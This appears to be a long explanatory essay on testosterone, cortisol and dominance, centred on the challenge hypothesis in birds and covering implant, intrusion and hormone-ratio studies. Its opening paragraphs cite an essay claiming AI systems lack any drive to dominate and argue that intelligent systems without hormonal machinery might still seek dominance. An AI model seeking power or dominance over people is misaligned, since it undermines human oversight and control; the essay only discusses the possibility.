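# Testosterone, the challenge hypothesis and the hormonal control of dominance

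## Testosterone, cortisol and what dominance means

Testosterone is a steroid hormone that acts on body and brain. The testes make most of it, and the ovaries and the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, make smaller amounts. It is an androgen, one of the hormones that act on the androgen receptor. Popular belief and much scientific writing also hold that it makes males fight, compete and want to dominate. This belief raises the more general question of whether the wish to dominate others requires special biological machinery. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, relies on the view that it does when it argues that AI systems never acquired the impulse because they never evolved.

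The existence of such machinery would not show that anything without it, however clever, will have no wish to dominate. That would follow only if the machinery were the only source of the wish, and one working example in mice or humans does not establish that. Testosterone is the usual candidate for this machinery, so we start with what the hormone does.

### How the body releases testosterone and cortisol

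Control of testosterone begins in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Neurons there secrete gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH), which causes the pituitary gland to release luteinizing hormone (LH). LH travels in the blood to the testes, where it stimulates Leydig cells to make testosterone. Testosterone then suppresses the release of GnRH and LH, so a high level tends to correct itself. GnRH neurons have no androgen receptors. According to *Analysis of androgen receptor expression and activity in the mouse brain*, the feedback reaches them mostly through other hypothalamic cells that make the peptide kisspeptin.

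The supply of testosterone is uneven because the pituitary releases LH in about six bursts a day, with a high in the early morning and a low in the early evening, according to *A practical guide to male hypogonadism in the primary care setting*. Only 1–2% of the testosterone in the blood circulates free. The rest is bound to proteins, one of which holds it so tightly that little of that share can act on cells. In their review *Testosterone and Dominance in Men*, Mazur and Booth (1997) put a normal man's level at about ten nanograms per millilitre of blood and a woman's at roughly a seventh of that, and warned that a man's reading can change considerably within a few minutes.

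In the brain, testosterone affects only cells with a suitable receptor. It can bind to the androgen receptor directly, or the enzyme aromatase can first convert it into estradiol, an estrogen, which binds to estrogen receptors. *Aromatase in the Human Brain* (Azcoitia, Mendez and Garcia-Segura, 2021) describes the enzyme as abundant in the thalamus, amygdala, hypothalamus, cortex and hippocampus, with similar amounts in men and women.

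Much of what people think of as male behaviour depends on the estrogen route. Male zebra finches sing less after castration and resume if given either testosterone or estradiol, according to Noba's *Hormones & Behavior*, a textbook module. Male mice that lack the gene for aromatase, the enzyme that converts testosterone to estradiol, do not attack intruders. The two routes also interact. Nishiike, Maki and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-derived estrogens facilitate male-typical behaviors by potentiating androgen receptor signaling in medaka*, found that estrogens made in the brain of this small fish strengthen signalling by the androgen receptor. Blocking one route may therefore weaken the other, and blocking only the androgen receptor does not remove all of testosterone's influence. Territorial aggression also rises with circulating testosterone in female songbirds, according to work cited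 by Smiley, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022) in *Beyond a biased binary*.

Cortisol is the main human stress hormone; birds and rodents use the closely related corticosterone. Its release follows a similar chain. Under stress, the hypothalamus secretes corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which makes the pituitary release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH). ACTH causes the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which then inhibits further ACTH release. This response is slower than the adrenaline response and lasts longer. Physical danger triggers it, but so do some purely social situations. Contests for rank usually involve both of the social triggers that *Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development* singles out: threats a person cannot control and the prospect of being judged by others.

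The two hormonal systems also affect each other. In *Testosterone and Aggressive Behavior in Man*, Batrinos (2012) writes that cortisol inhibits GnRH, which lowers testosterone, while testosterone more weakly inhibits CRH. If someone's testosterone is low after they lose a frightening contest, either the defeat or the fright may have lowered it.

### Lasting effects and passing ones

Endocrinologists distinguish between the organizational effects of hormones on the nervous system, which are lasting and result from exposure during sensitive periods of development, and activational effects, which are reversible and occur in adults. The terms go back to a 1959 paper by Phoenix, Goy, Gerall and Young.

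Testosterone given to adult mice does little to increase fighting if their brains missed the hormone in the first days of life. Noba describes experiments in which male mice castrated before the sixth day of life fought little, even when they received testosterone as adults. Females that lost their ovaries in the same first days and received androgens as adults did not fight like males either. Animals of both sexes that received testosterone in the first days and again in adulthood fought about as much as ordinary males. Part of the early effect depends on estrogen. *Neuroestrogen regulation of socio-sexual behavior of males* reports that in the mice without aromatase, estradiol partly restored fighting if treatment began soon after birth, but not if it began a week later.

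In humans the early exposure comes mostly before birth. Hines, Constantinescu and Spencer (2015) report in *Early androgen exposure and human gender development* that testosterone is high in male fetuses from about week 8 to week 24 of gestation and again in the first months of life. They conclude that people exposed to unusual androgen levels in the womb, through a genetic condition or a drug their mothers took, show more male-typical play in childhood and a greater tendency to physical aggression. The evidence comes from these cases because the mouse experiment can't be done on children. Hines and colleagues call the findings on play and aggression consistent, though eighteen years earlier Mazur and Booth found that the human studies had methodological problems and were not fully consistent.

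Puberty is another sensitive period, at least in some rodents. *Peri-pubertal exposure to testicular hormones organizes response to novel environments* notes that male hamsters castrated before puberty were less aggressive as adults than males castrated after it. Mazur and Booth favoured a less direct explanation for boys. They relied on a three-year study by Richard Udry's group, which followed boys to the age of 15 or 16 and found no correlation between testosterone and behaviour in the later years. In their view, the hormone makes a boy bigger and more muscular and deepens his voice, and his parents, teachers and peers then start treating him differently. He may well become more assertive as a result, without the hormone acting on his motives.

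This limits what an experiment on adults can show. If researchers give men testosterone and see no change in their behavior, the result is evidence against a temporary effect of that dose, but it doesn't show whether testosterone in the womb shaped how those men compete.

### Baseline and pulse

Baseline testosterone is an individual's level at rest. A pulse is a rise that lasts minutes to hours, for example after a fight or a sexual encounter. A man with a modest baseline may have large pulses, and the reverse is also possible.

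A single blood sample cannot separate lasting differences in testosterone between individuals from the effects of recent activity and time of day. Kempenaers, Peters and Foerster (2007), in *Sources of individual variation in plasma testosterone levels*, report that in one population of blue tits in Vienna, the highest male level during the breeding period was 200 times the lowest. Among breeding pectoral sandpipers in Alaska, the highest level was more than 800 times the lowest. Some of that spread must reflect lasting differences between birds, and some must reflect what each bird had just been doing.

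The distinction also changes how to interpret a correlation. Mazur and Booth contrasted a basal model, in which testosterone is a stable trait that influences behaviour, with a reciprocal model, in which testosterone is both cause and effect. Older studies of prisoners found higher testosterone in the more violent men. Under the basal model, the hormone helped make them violent, but under the reciprocal model, frequent fighting may have raised their testosterone. *Moderating and mediating mechanisms of the association between endogenous testosterone and aggression* summarizes a meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues, which found aggression very weakly related to baseline testosterone and somewhat more strongly to short-term changes, with a significant relation only in male samples. Both links are weak, but the stronger link to short-term changes is a reason to take those changes seriously.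 The challenge hypothesis, the subject of the next section, concerns short-term rises in testosterone.

### Aggression, dominance, status and the wish for power

Much confusion in this field comes from studies that measure one thing and report another. Aggression is behaviour meant to harm or drive off another individual. Dominance is a relationship in which one individual regularly gets its way over another, through force, threat or the other's yielding. A mother rat that attacks an animal near her litter is aggressive, but her attack need not involve rank. A school bully who has not hit anyone for a year is still dominant if others fear him and let him have the seat he wants.

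Mazur and Booth stressed the distinction between dominance and aggression because people often compete without intending to injure anyone, as in elections, spelling bees and contests for promotion. They suggested that testosterone in men might be linked mainly to dominance, and to aggression only when someone asserts dominance aggressively. The idea is attractive but hard to test in mice, because rodents typically assert dominance by attacking.

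Status is rank in a group. Dominance is one way to gain it, and prestige, which is respect freely given, is another. Colleagues defer to a respected expert on bridges even though they could ignore her without being punished, so she has high status without dominating anyone. Mazur and Booth define dominant behaviour as acting to achieve or maintain high status over another, which covers both the expert who works at her reputation and the bully. A finding about "dominance" in their sense may therefore be about the wish for respect.

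Power-seeking is acting to gain control over resources or other agents, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. A drive is a standing motivation to reach some state for its own sake. A planner who gathers money only to fund a clinic is seeking power in a mild, instrumental way, but she has no drive for it. She stops once the clinic is funded, whereas someone with a drive for money or control would carry on.

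Experimenters can study an animal's motives by seeing what it will work for. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a male mouse pokes its nose into a port to gain access to a weaker male. Over weeks, most males learned to prefer that port, and they attacked as soon as the other mouse appeared. When the researchers silenced a small part of the hypothalamus, the mice poked less for a fight but just as much for water. Hashikawa and colleagues compare the cells there with those that govern hunger and thirst. These results are good evidence of a drive to attack, but they don't show a drive to hold rank, because the task rewards the mouse with a fight and does not measure whether it also wants the standing that comes from winning.

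### What would count as machinery for dominance

What a mechanism is for and how it works are separate questions, but evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about the other. Noba gives the example of the hormones that ripen sperm and eggs, which also promote mating, so animals mate when fertilization is possible. This explains why natural selection kept the link, but not which neurons or receptors are involved.

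Mazur and Booth similarly argue that a mechanism for dominating others would spread because it helps an individual win resources and mates. They may be right, but the advantage would be the same whether the mechanism used testosterone, some other chemical, or a general ability to learn what works.

Three questions help in judging any claim that a hormone is the mechanism behind dominance. Is the hormone necessary, so that dominance-seeking disappears without it? Is it sufficient, so that adding it produces dominance-seeking? Is it specific to dominance, or does it also change much else?

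The standard way to test whether a hormone is necessary for a behavior is to remove it and then replace it. In his 2017 book chapter *Testosterone's Bum Rap*, Sapolsky reports that castration sharply lowers average aggression and that replacement testosterone restores it. But some aggression remains even with no androgens left, and the more a male fought before castration, the more he keeps fighting afterwards. Testosterone therefore seems necessary for the usual amount of aggression, but not for all aggression.

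Mazur and Booth describe a 1939 experiment that tested whether testosterone is sufficient to raise rank. Allee and colleagues injected low-ranking hens with a form of the hormone. The hens became aggressive and all rose in the pecking order, some to the top. But they also grew larger combs and stopped laying, and some crowed or courted other hens. Testosterone had changed a whole set of traits, any of which might have helped a hen rise, so the experiment does not show that it acts specifically on dominance. Without the requirement of specificity, almost anything could count as part of the mechanism of dominance. Food would count, for example, because a starving stag will not fight for rank.

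Even a hormone that did well on all three counts could affect dominance in either of two ways. It might create a motive, so that an animal with no interest in rank acquires one. Or it might change when, how readily or how hard the animal acts on a motive it already has. Noba describes hormones in general in the second way, as changing the probability of a behaviour in the appropriate situation. Castration experiments rarely show which description is right, because fighting falls in both cases.

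Sapolsky's favourite illustration is a 1977 study of talapoin monkeys, in which researchers gave testosterone to the middle-ranking male of each group. In a group of five, the third-ranking male bullied the two males below him more but did not challenge the two above him. The extra aggression followed the existing hierarchy, which suggests that testosterone had not given him an ambition to rise.

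*Social control of hypothalamus-mediated male aggression* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports a more direct test. The researchers fitted certain hypothalamic neurons of male mice with an artificial receptor, so that a drug would switch the cells on. They then castrated the mice and waited three weeks, until testosterone had fallen to undetectable levels. Without the drug, the castrated males rarely attacked. With it, they attacked about as much as males that still had their testes, so they could still attack without detectable testosterone. The drug also made males attack females, whom they would ordinarily court, so one should not read too much motive into the attacks. Surroundings mattered as well. When males were placed in a stranger's cage, the drug led 86% of those that had lived alone to start a fight, against 24% of those that had lived with other males.

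Those castrated males had grown up with testosterone, however, so the experiment tests what the hormone does in adults. When Yang and colleagues switched on the same neurons in females, none attacked, which suggests that early hormones create the capacity to attack and later ones adjust it. But Hashikawa and colleagues list an experiment in which stimulating a closely overlapping set of cells with light made females attack, so early exposure may have changed how easily the circuit fires more than whether it exists.

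## The challenge hypothesis in birds

Around 1970, new assays let biologists measure hormones in the blood of wild animals as well as captive ones. Wingfield, Ramenofsky and colleagues (2019), in *Whither the challenge hypothesis?*, recall that hormone profiles in natural habitats differed from those in captivity and often from what biologists had predicted. A wild mallard drake, for example, pairs with one female, and his testosterone falls as soon as she starts to incubate. Domesticated mallards are promiscuous, and their testosterone stays high for longer. Wingfield (1984), in *Androgens and Mating Systems*, reports this contrast but warns against relying too heavily on comparisons between wild and domesticated birds.

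The seasonal pattern of testosterone also differed between wild species. In white-crowned sparrows and song sparrows, which are normally monogamous, male testosterone is high in early spring, drops when the female begins to incubate and stays low even if the pair produces several more clutches. In red-winged blackbirds, which are polygynous (one male mates with several females), it stays high throughout incubation. All these males court, copulate and make sperm, so the basic needs of breeding cannot explain the difference.

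Field experiments suggested that rivals might raise a male bird's testosterone. In a simulated territorial intrusion, researchers place a decoy or play a rival's recorded song on a resident male's territory. When Wingfield tested free-living song sparrows this way, their testosterone rose within 10 to 30 minutes. Wingfield (2005), in *A continuing saga*, traces the challenge hypothesis to this result, to work on captive Japanese quail and to a 1979 study by Harding and Follett, who found that aggressive encounters changed hormone levels in wild red-winged blackbirds. If rivals raise testosterone, wild males should have higher levels than captive males, because they face more challenges. *Seasonal Differences of Gene Expression Profiles in Song Sparrow (Melospiza melodia) Hypothalamus* gives this explanation for the difference between wild and captive song sparrows.

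Wingfield, Hegner, Dufty and Ball (1990), in *The "Challenge Hypothesis"*, turned the idea into a general account. They drew on seasonal testosterone profiles from more than 20 species of free-living birds, from 6 orders and 14 families. The species included monogamous, polygynous and polyandrous birds (in polyandry, one female mates with several males). According to the hypothesis, contests with other males over status and mates, and the presence of fertile females, tend to raise a male's testosterone. Testosterone is associated with aggression only when social relations are unstable, for example while males are establishing territories.

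### Three levels and a ratio

The hypothesis distinguishes three levels of testosterone, which Goymann, Landys and Wingfield (2007), in *Distinguishing seasonal androgen responses from male-male androgen responsiveness*, restate.

Level A is the testosterone level outside the breeding season, when the testes release a little testosterone, enough to maintain the feedback on GnRH and LH. Level B is the breeding baseline. Longer days and other environmental signals raise males to this level every spring, and it is enough for sperm production, reproductive behaviour and the development of some male sexual characters. Level C is the maximum, which males reach when they compete with other males or are near receptive females. The rise from B to C depends mostly on what other birds do, and it varies in size and duration.

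Level B describes a population at one stage of its season, so it is not the same thing as an individual's baseline testosterone.

The 1990 paper also introduced a measure of how far testosterone rises above what breeding requires, the androgen responsiveness, or R:

R = (C − A) / (B − A)

The numerator is the full rise from the non-breeding level (A) to the peak (C), and the denominator is the part of that rise needed for breeding (A to B). Level A is usually too low to detect, and if it is treated as zero, the formula reduces to C/B.

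As an invented example, suppose that in a monogamous species A is 0.1 nanograms per millilitre, B is 1 and C is 5. R is then 4.9 divided by 0.9, or about 5.4, and the shortcut C/B gives 5. Suppose a polygynous species has the same A and C, but its males stay at about 4 throughout the breeding season. R is then 4.9 divided by 3.9, or about 1.3, and the shortcut gives 1.25. The polygynous males have far more testosterone over the season, but their R is much smaller because their levels are already close to C. The shortcut fails only where A is substantial. If A were 0.5 in the monogamous species, R would be 9, but C/B would still be 5.

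R is therefore a poor guide to how much testosterone a bird has. A species whose testosterone rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has the same C/B as one whose testosterone rises from 1 to 5.

For blue tits, Goymann and colleagues give an undetectable Level A, a Level B of 0.6 while the parents care for young and a Level C of 5.4 during egg-laying, so R is 9. But these figures come from sampling males at different points in the season, so the high average during egg-laying could be due to rivals, females or the time of year. Goymann and colleagues therefore call this version of R the seasonal androgen response and distinguish it from the rise after a staged challenge, which the next section covers.

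### Fighting or feeding

Testosterone helps a male fight and court, but according to the challenge hypothesis he lets it fall because high levels often interfere with caring for his young. A male that sings and patrols all day has little time to collect insects for his young. How long he should keep his testosterone high depends on how much they need him and how much he stands to gain from competing.

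In a monogamous species whose young need a father's help, a male's testosterone should rise to Level C only when the benefit is greatest, which is while he is setting up a territory, when another male challenges him or when his mate is fertile. Otherwise it should stay near Level B. His breeding baseline is low and his peaks are high, so R should be large. In a polygynous species whose males do little or nothing for their young, males always have another rival or receptive female to respond to, and high testosterone has little care to disrupt. Their testosterone should stay close to Level C throughout breeding, so R should be small. Polygynous males that do help at the nest should have intermediate values of R.

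Monogamy alone is not enough to predict a large R, though. Western gulls are monogamous but rarely have high androgen levels. Goymann and colleagues link this to a lack of competition for territories and mates, without which the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a peak.

The 1990 paper found the expected relation between R, mating system and fathers' care, and Goymann and colleagues repeated a version of the comparison. They scored each species from 1 to 3 for how long in the season males fight and from 1 to 2 for how much care fathers give, then divided one score by the other. Species with less fighting and more care had a larger seasonal R. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are crude, and their sample was too small to correct for ancestry. That correction matters because related species resemble each other and so are not independent tests.

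Hirschenhauser and colleagues did correct for ancestry in 2003. Their results were similar, except that the effect of paternal care disappeared. This leaves a gap in the evidence, since care is half of the trade-off. One response came from Lynn and colleagues, who had found that testosterone does not suppress care in every species. They proposed that where a nest is sure to fail without the father, males should have evolved to be insensitive to testosterone's effect on care. This may well be right, but it makes the trade-off harder to test, because a species in which testosterone does not affect care can now count as an exception the theory allows. To avoid this problem, researchers have to establish how much a nest needs the father before they look at how testosterone affects him.

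A more recent comparison of two shorebirds that breed in the Arctic had mixed results. *Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences* covers the polygynous pectoral sandpiper, whose females care for the young alone, and the polyandrous red phalarope, whose males do all the caring. Male sandpipers had more baseline testosterone than male phalaropes, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers injected GnRH to trigger testosterone release, males of both species responded strongly and the size of the increase did not differ, so the sandpipers' baseline was still below their maximum. However, the injection measures how much testosterone the testes can release, and a male may never release nearly that much when he meets a rival.

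### What implants do to fathers

Comparisons between species cannot show that testosterone causes any of this, so researchers test it by implanting small tubes of crystalline testosterone under the skin of wild males. The implants keep the hormone at its spring high while other males' levels fall.

Hegner and Wingfield (1987), in *Effects of Experimental Manipulation of Testosterone Levels on Parental Investment*, studied 29 male house sparrows breeding in nest boxes on farms in New York State. When the nestlings were four to six days old, ten fathers received testosterone implants, nine received empty tubes, and ten received flutamide, which blocks the action of androgens in the tissues. The testosterone implants raised males' levels to about 10.6 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 3.7 in the controls. The treated males' level was high but within the range of untreated males at their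 peak.

| | Testosterone | Empty implant | Flutamide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's feeding visits per nestling per hour, days 8–10 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| The same, days 11–14 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| First brood: average share that starved | 37% | 2% | 7% |
| First brood: young fledged per nest | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Second brood: average share that starved | 67% | 38% | 25% |
| Second brood: young fledged per nest | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

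The difference in feeding was clear for the older nestlings but not statistically significant for the younger ones. Fathers with extra testosterone spent more time singing, courting and defending the box, and half of them lost their entire second brood to starvation.

Control males fed the young as often as their mates did until the young were nine days old, but over the next two days their share of the visits fell to about 20%. House sparrows start another brood soon after the first, and a male's testosterone normally rises at this point. Males given flutamide, which blocks androgens, kept feeding as often as their mates until the young left. Added testosterone cut care short, and the two results together are much better evidence than either alone.

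Flutamide did no obvious harm to the males, which kept their nest boxes and copulated normally. Hegner and Wingfield concluded that a male does not need high testosterone to hold a site and a mate he already has, though he may need it to win them or to defend them when challenged. They did not test paternity, so they could not rule out that the flutamide males were feeding other males' chicks. Many of the extra young in those nests were also underweight and had poor chances of survival after leaving.

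The harm to the young depends on the mother as well. In *Testosterone and Avian Life Histories*, Ketterson, Nolan and colleagues (1992) gave implants to male dark-eyed juncos, a small songbird, in the mountains of Virginia. They chose by coin toss which males got testosterone, and the people watching the nests did not know which males had received it. Treated fathers made 33% of the pair's feeding trips in the first few days after hatching and 23% by the end, against 55% and 47% for controls. The treated males' mates made up the whole difference, making 8.3 trips an hour in the last days before fledging, compared with 5.2 for the mates of control males. At ten days old, the young in treated males' nests were about as numerous and as heavy as those in control males' nests.

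De Ridder, Pinxten and Eens sort the implant studies by whether females made up for their mates' reduced feeding. In some species they did, and the males' reproductive success did not fall. In others, males with implants produced fewer fledglings. The review places house sparrows among the species without compensation, which is a little too simple. Female house sparrows whose mates had testosterone implants fed younger nestlings more often than other females did, but not enough to compensate fully. The implant studies show fairly consistently that high testosterone reduces a father's feeding. The trade-off also requires that this reduction lower his reproductive success, which it did only in some species.

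### More mates, and at what price

The benefit side of the trade-off is that high testosterone can bring a male more mates. In an experiment reported in Wingfield's 1984 paper, eight male song sparrows received testosterone implants and eight received empty ones in early spring, as males were setting up territories. All eight controls had one mate each. Of the males with testosterone, six had two mates, one had three and one had a single mate. A similar experiment on white-crowned sparrows gave an average of 1.9 mates for eight treated males and exactly one for nine controls. Wingfield had never found a naturally polygynous male in either population.

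Wingfield suggests that testosterone changed the mating system largely by giving females more ground to live on, rather than by making males want more mates. The treated song sparrows held territories of about 2,950 square metres, twice the size of the controls' 1,470. Female song sparrows also defend territories and do not usually tolerate each other, but two can settle apart on a large enough territory. The treated males also kept courting for longer.

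The treated males did not take the extra ground from their neighbours either, whose territories were about as large as those of the controls' neighbours. Wingfield thought the treated males would have found it difficult to expand if they had received the implants after all the males had arrived. As in the talapoin monkeys, the extra aggression did not displace established rivals.

A surplus of females can also lead to polygyny without testosterone implants. When other researchers removed some males from an island population of song sparrows, leaving more females than males, the remaining males became polygynous. Among the Virginia juncos, males outnumbered females, and Ketterson and colleagues saw no polygyny in treated males. Later implants, given in early spring before the males had territories, did not produce any either. Testosterone seems to help a male gain a second mate when one is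 available.

Testosterone did help male juncos reproduce. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *Physiological Effects on Demography*, analysed nine breeding seasons of the same long-running experiment and found that treated males survived less well but fathered more young outside their own pair. Discover's *When Testosterone Turns Toxic* reports that treated males had a 38% chance of surviving to the next year, compared with 44% for controls, and fathered 83 young outside the pair, compared with 68. Overall, the treated males' reproductive fitness was 35% higher.

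It took a long time to determine whether testosterone reduces survival because samples were small. In the 1992 paper, 22 of 32 treated males returned the following year, compared with 15 of 29 controls, the opposite of what would be expected if testosterone reduced survival. Ketterson and colleagues noted at the time that their sample could detect only a large effect.

The higher overall fitness was surprising and is hard to reconcile with the challenge hypothesis. If the natural rise and fall of testosterone is the best compromise between competing and caring for young, males with artificially high levels should do worse. Reed and colleagues looked for hidden disadvantages and found that treated males had smaller offspring, which were less likely to survive after leaving the nest. Young treated males also attracted older, more experienced females, which would normally breed well, but these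 pairs bred poorly. Reed and colleagues suggest that these effects on mates and offspring might keep a high-testosterone type from spreading, or that something else about the birds' biology prevents it from arising.

Another reason for caution about the 35% is that when a treated male fathers a chick in a neighbour's nest, the neighbour loses one. If every male had high testosterone, much of that advantage would cancel out, but the poorer survival would remain. The experiment shows that a few males can gain from extra testosterone when they compete with ordinary males, but not that the whole population has too little.

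### After the intruder has gone

In nearly every species that shows a rise in testosterone during staged intrusions, the rise comes after the resident male has started to attack. It therefore cannot have triggered the attack, and its function has to be explained some other way.

In 1990, Wingfield and colleagues proposed that the rise in testosterone during a challenge keeps aggression going, especially if the intruder is persistent. They tested this on free-living song sparrows by staging encounters with a decoy intruder (summarized in Wingfield's 2005 commentary). In spring, males whose testosterone had risen during the encounter went on singing, patrolling and attacking other birds for 24 hours after the decoy was removed. In autumn, when song sparrows have no detectable testosterone, males responded to the decoy much as they did in spring, but their testosterone did not rise and they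 stopped within minutes of its removal. When the researchers gave males testosterone implants in autumn, their aggression again persisted long after the decoy was gone.

Wingfield thinks the resident is advertising his victory. As far as the resident can tell, the intruder has fled, and a day of singing and patrolling shows the neighbours that the territory still has an owner. A separate account, *Endocrinology of aggression in the nonbreeding season*, fits this fairly well. Male song sparrows with testosterone implants were more aggressive than controls during and after a simulated intrusion, and the difference appeared larger afterwards.

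Testosterone's effect is thus not limited to the aftermath, at least at the dose an implant gives. The autumn experiments show that high testosterone is enough to bring persistence back. But an implant keeps testosterone high for weeks, and a short pulse might not do the same, although the spring result makes it plausible that it would.

### The limits of the hypothesis

The challenge hypothesis holds that, in breeding males, testosterone rises in response to rivals and fertile females, and that testosterone above Level B makes aggression more frequent, more intense and longer-lasting. Under this hypothesis, testosterone is not a general cause of aggression, and most popular beliefs about the hormone do not follow from the hypothesis.

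The challenge hypothesis predicts that once neighbouring males have settled their boundaries, their testosterone levels will not correlate with their aggression or rank. A male who has held the best territory for years without a serious challenge may have no more testosterone than his neighbour.

Aggression also does not require a rise in testosterone. Sparrows fight in autumn without one, and they still responded to an intruder after castration (see the later section on dominance without testosterone). Level B is enough for a male to behave like a breeding male. If he is already disposed to defend a territory, the rise to Level C adjusts how hard and how long he competes. The hypothesis concerns when and how strongly an animal acts on a motive, but it does not explain where the motive comes from.

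The scope of the hypothesis is also limited by its evidence, which came mostly from male birds. Wingfield, Hegner, Dufty and Ball thought that their conclusions might apply equally to all classes of vertebrates, and the paper on gene expression in song sparrows counts supporting studies in over 85 bird species and more than 150 other vertebrates. That count means little unless it is compared with the number of contrary findings. Fighting by castrated males is compatible with the hypothesis, but field biologists have found several species in which breeding males drive off rivals without any rise in testosterone, which counts against it.

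## Do males raise testosterone when challenged?

The challenge hypothesis predicts that a breeding male's testosterone will rise when a rival appears on his territory, which field biologists can test directly. Testosterone does rise in song sparrows, but not in most of the other birds that researchers have tested. Much of the early evidence for the prediction came from a different measurement.

### What a staged intrusion measures

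Simulated territorial intrusions are easy to stage but harder to interpret. *Territorial behaviour and testosterone in male black redstarts (Phoenicurus ochruros)* (Apfelbeck, 2011) describes a typical one, carried out on a small European songbird. Apfelbeck put a stuffed male in a protective wire cage in the middle of a resident's territory, played recorded redstart song, and for ten minutes noted how soon the owner approached, how long he stayed within five metres, and whether he threatened, sang or attacked. Apfelbeck then opened baited traps, kept the song playing until the owner entered one, on average after 35 minutes, and took blood from a wing vein a few minutes later.

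Catching a male to sample him before the challenge would disturb him, so researchers usually compare challenged males with unchallenged ones from the same population. Some of Apfelbeck's controls entered the traps while looking for food. Others came to the same decoy and song as the challenged males, but Apfelbeck caught them within ten minutes, because testosterone in song sparrows had taken longer than that to rise.

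A result is positive if the challenged males average more testosterone than the controls, by more than chance would explain. Dividing the challenged males' average by the controls' average gives a version of R, the androgen responsiveness, that measures the response to a rival. If challenged males average 3 nanograms per millilitre and controls average 2, this R is 1.5. A value below 1 means that testosterone fell.

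A single negative result is weak evidence, because males of one population differ so widely in testosterone that a comparison of two small groups can easily miss a real rise. The intrusion may also be too short. Goymann and colleagues point out that spotted antbirds showed a change only after two hours of recorded song, while several studies that found nothing had stopped after ten minutes. Song sparrows responded only when researchers combined the song with a live decoy. These problems can hide a rise, but they do not explain why testosterone falls in some species.

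### Seasonal change and the response to a rival

Wingfield and his co-authors defined R as a hormonal response to social interactions, but the R they compared across species in 1990 was seasonal, so it also reflects day length, food and whatever else changes in spring. Pappano and Beehner (2014), in *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge*, write that most studies claiming to support the hypothesis also rely on seasonal changes. They add that the original hypothesis did not separate a rise in testosterone in preparation for contests from a rise in response to them.

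Blue tits have a seasonal R of 9, which suggests a strong response to competition, but males' testosterone fell when researchers placed a caged decoy on their territories. Testosterone also falls in great tits, and male European nuthatches respond aggressively to an intruder without a rise in testosterone, according to Newman and Soma (2011).

To find out whether the blue tit was an exception, Goymann and colleagues collected data on all the bird species they knew of in which someone had measured testosterone during territorial contests between breeding males. They calculated both versions of R for each species. Overall, the two versions did not correlate significantly (Spearman's rho was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Statistical tests on ratios can mislead, so they repeated the comparison with standardized effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by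 the spread among individuals. The correlation was then practically zero.

They also replaced the seasonal R with the response to a rival in the comparison that had supported the hypothesis since 1990, and the relation with male aggression and fathers' care disappeared. This is the most damaging result in the paper, because it means a species can have the seasonal profile the hypothesis predicts while its males show no hormonal response to a rival.

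Males of species that have several broods a year generally raised their testosterone during intrusions. In species with a single brood, the average response was close to zero, even though these species had the highest seasonal R. Goymann and colleagues suggest that birds with time for only one brood have to follow a stricter timetable, in which testosterone prepares males to fight at the start of the season but does not sustain their aggression afterwards. Consistent with this, testosterone treatment did not make male blue tits sing or fight other males more. Males of single-brood species respond to intruders with a rise in corticosterone instead, which may supply energy for the fight.

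Their other explanation is that the response depends on how much the young need their father. Where a nest would fail without the male, he should avoid a rise in testosterone while he has young. Where males give no care, their testosterone should already be high. A rival should produce a large rise only where a father helps but the brood could survive without him. This cannot account for all of the difference, because blue tits and great tits already lack the response before they have young to feed.

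It is also uncertain whether the number of broods is what matters. The sample was small, the analysis did not correct for shared ancestry, and one-brood species may differ from the others in many ways. Kempenaers and colleagues agreed that the intrusion results were mixed but argued that other explanations were possible. A better test would compare populations of a single species, some of which raise one brood and others several.

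### Males that could have responded

Black redstarts are such a species. They raise two or more broods a year in Upper Bavaria, at 500 to 600 metres, but typically only one in the Alps of South Tyrol, at 1,800 to 2,500 metres. Apfelbeck and Wolfgang Goymann sampled 107 birds across the two populations. If the number of broods determines the hormonal response, an intruder should have raised testosterone in the Bavarian males but not in the Alpine males.

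Neither did. The overall effect size was −0.07, meaning that challenged males averaged slightly less testosterone than controls, by about a fourteenth of the spread among individuals. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 0.40, which makes a large rise very unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The decoys were convincing enough. A few staged intrusions drew in real rivals, and the owners who faced them had no more testosterone than the rest.

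A male's testosterone might also fail to rise because his testes are already producing as much as they can. Apfelbeck tested this by injecting the males with GnRH, which triggers testosterone release, straight after the first blood sample. Half an hour later their levels had risen steeply, with an effect size of 1.1, so the redstarts could have raised their testosterone during the intrusion but did not. Earlier studies had not ruled out a limit on production because none had measured both the response to an intruder and the capacity to respond in the same birds.

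However, among the 31 males that did not attack the decoy, testosterone was lower the longer the intrusion had lasted, whereas it stayed high among the 12 that attacked. Perhaps attacking keeps testosterone up, or males whose testosterone stays up are readier to attack. With only one sample per male during the intrusion, the study cannot distinguish these explanations, and 12 attackers is a small sample. Still, a simple comparison of challenged and unchallenged males would have missed the pattern.

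Redstarts defend territories again in autumn, after they have moulted. The Bavarian males approached the decoy as quickly in autumn as in early spring, though fewer of them sang, and their testosterone was only about 0.04 nanograms per millilitre. It did not rise during the intrusion, but GnRH hardly raised it either, so the spring result is better evidence of whether rivals affect testosterone.

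A single encounter may be too small a disturbance, so Apfelbeck reports a further experiment with repeated intrusions. The males' behavioural response was stronger, but their testosterone still did not rise. Since the challenge hypothesis links testosterone to unstable social relations, researchers later removed males from their territories, so that newcomers moved in and the neighbours had to deal with them. The newcomers and neighbours had about as much testosterone as males in undisturbed areas, and GnRH again raised it in all of them.

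The timing of a GnRH injection matters. A male dark-eyed junco's response to GnRH changes over the breeding season, and in the figures that Goymann and colleagues compiled, juncos' testosterone rose more over the season than it did after an injection. That could not happen if every injection started from the same baseline and revealed the species' true maximum. An injection shows what a male can produce at that stage of the season, so it is most useful when given to the males that have just met the intruder, as with the redstarts.

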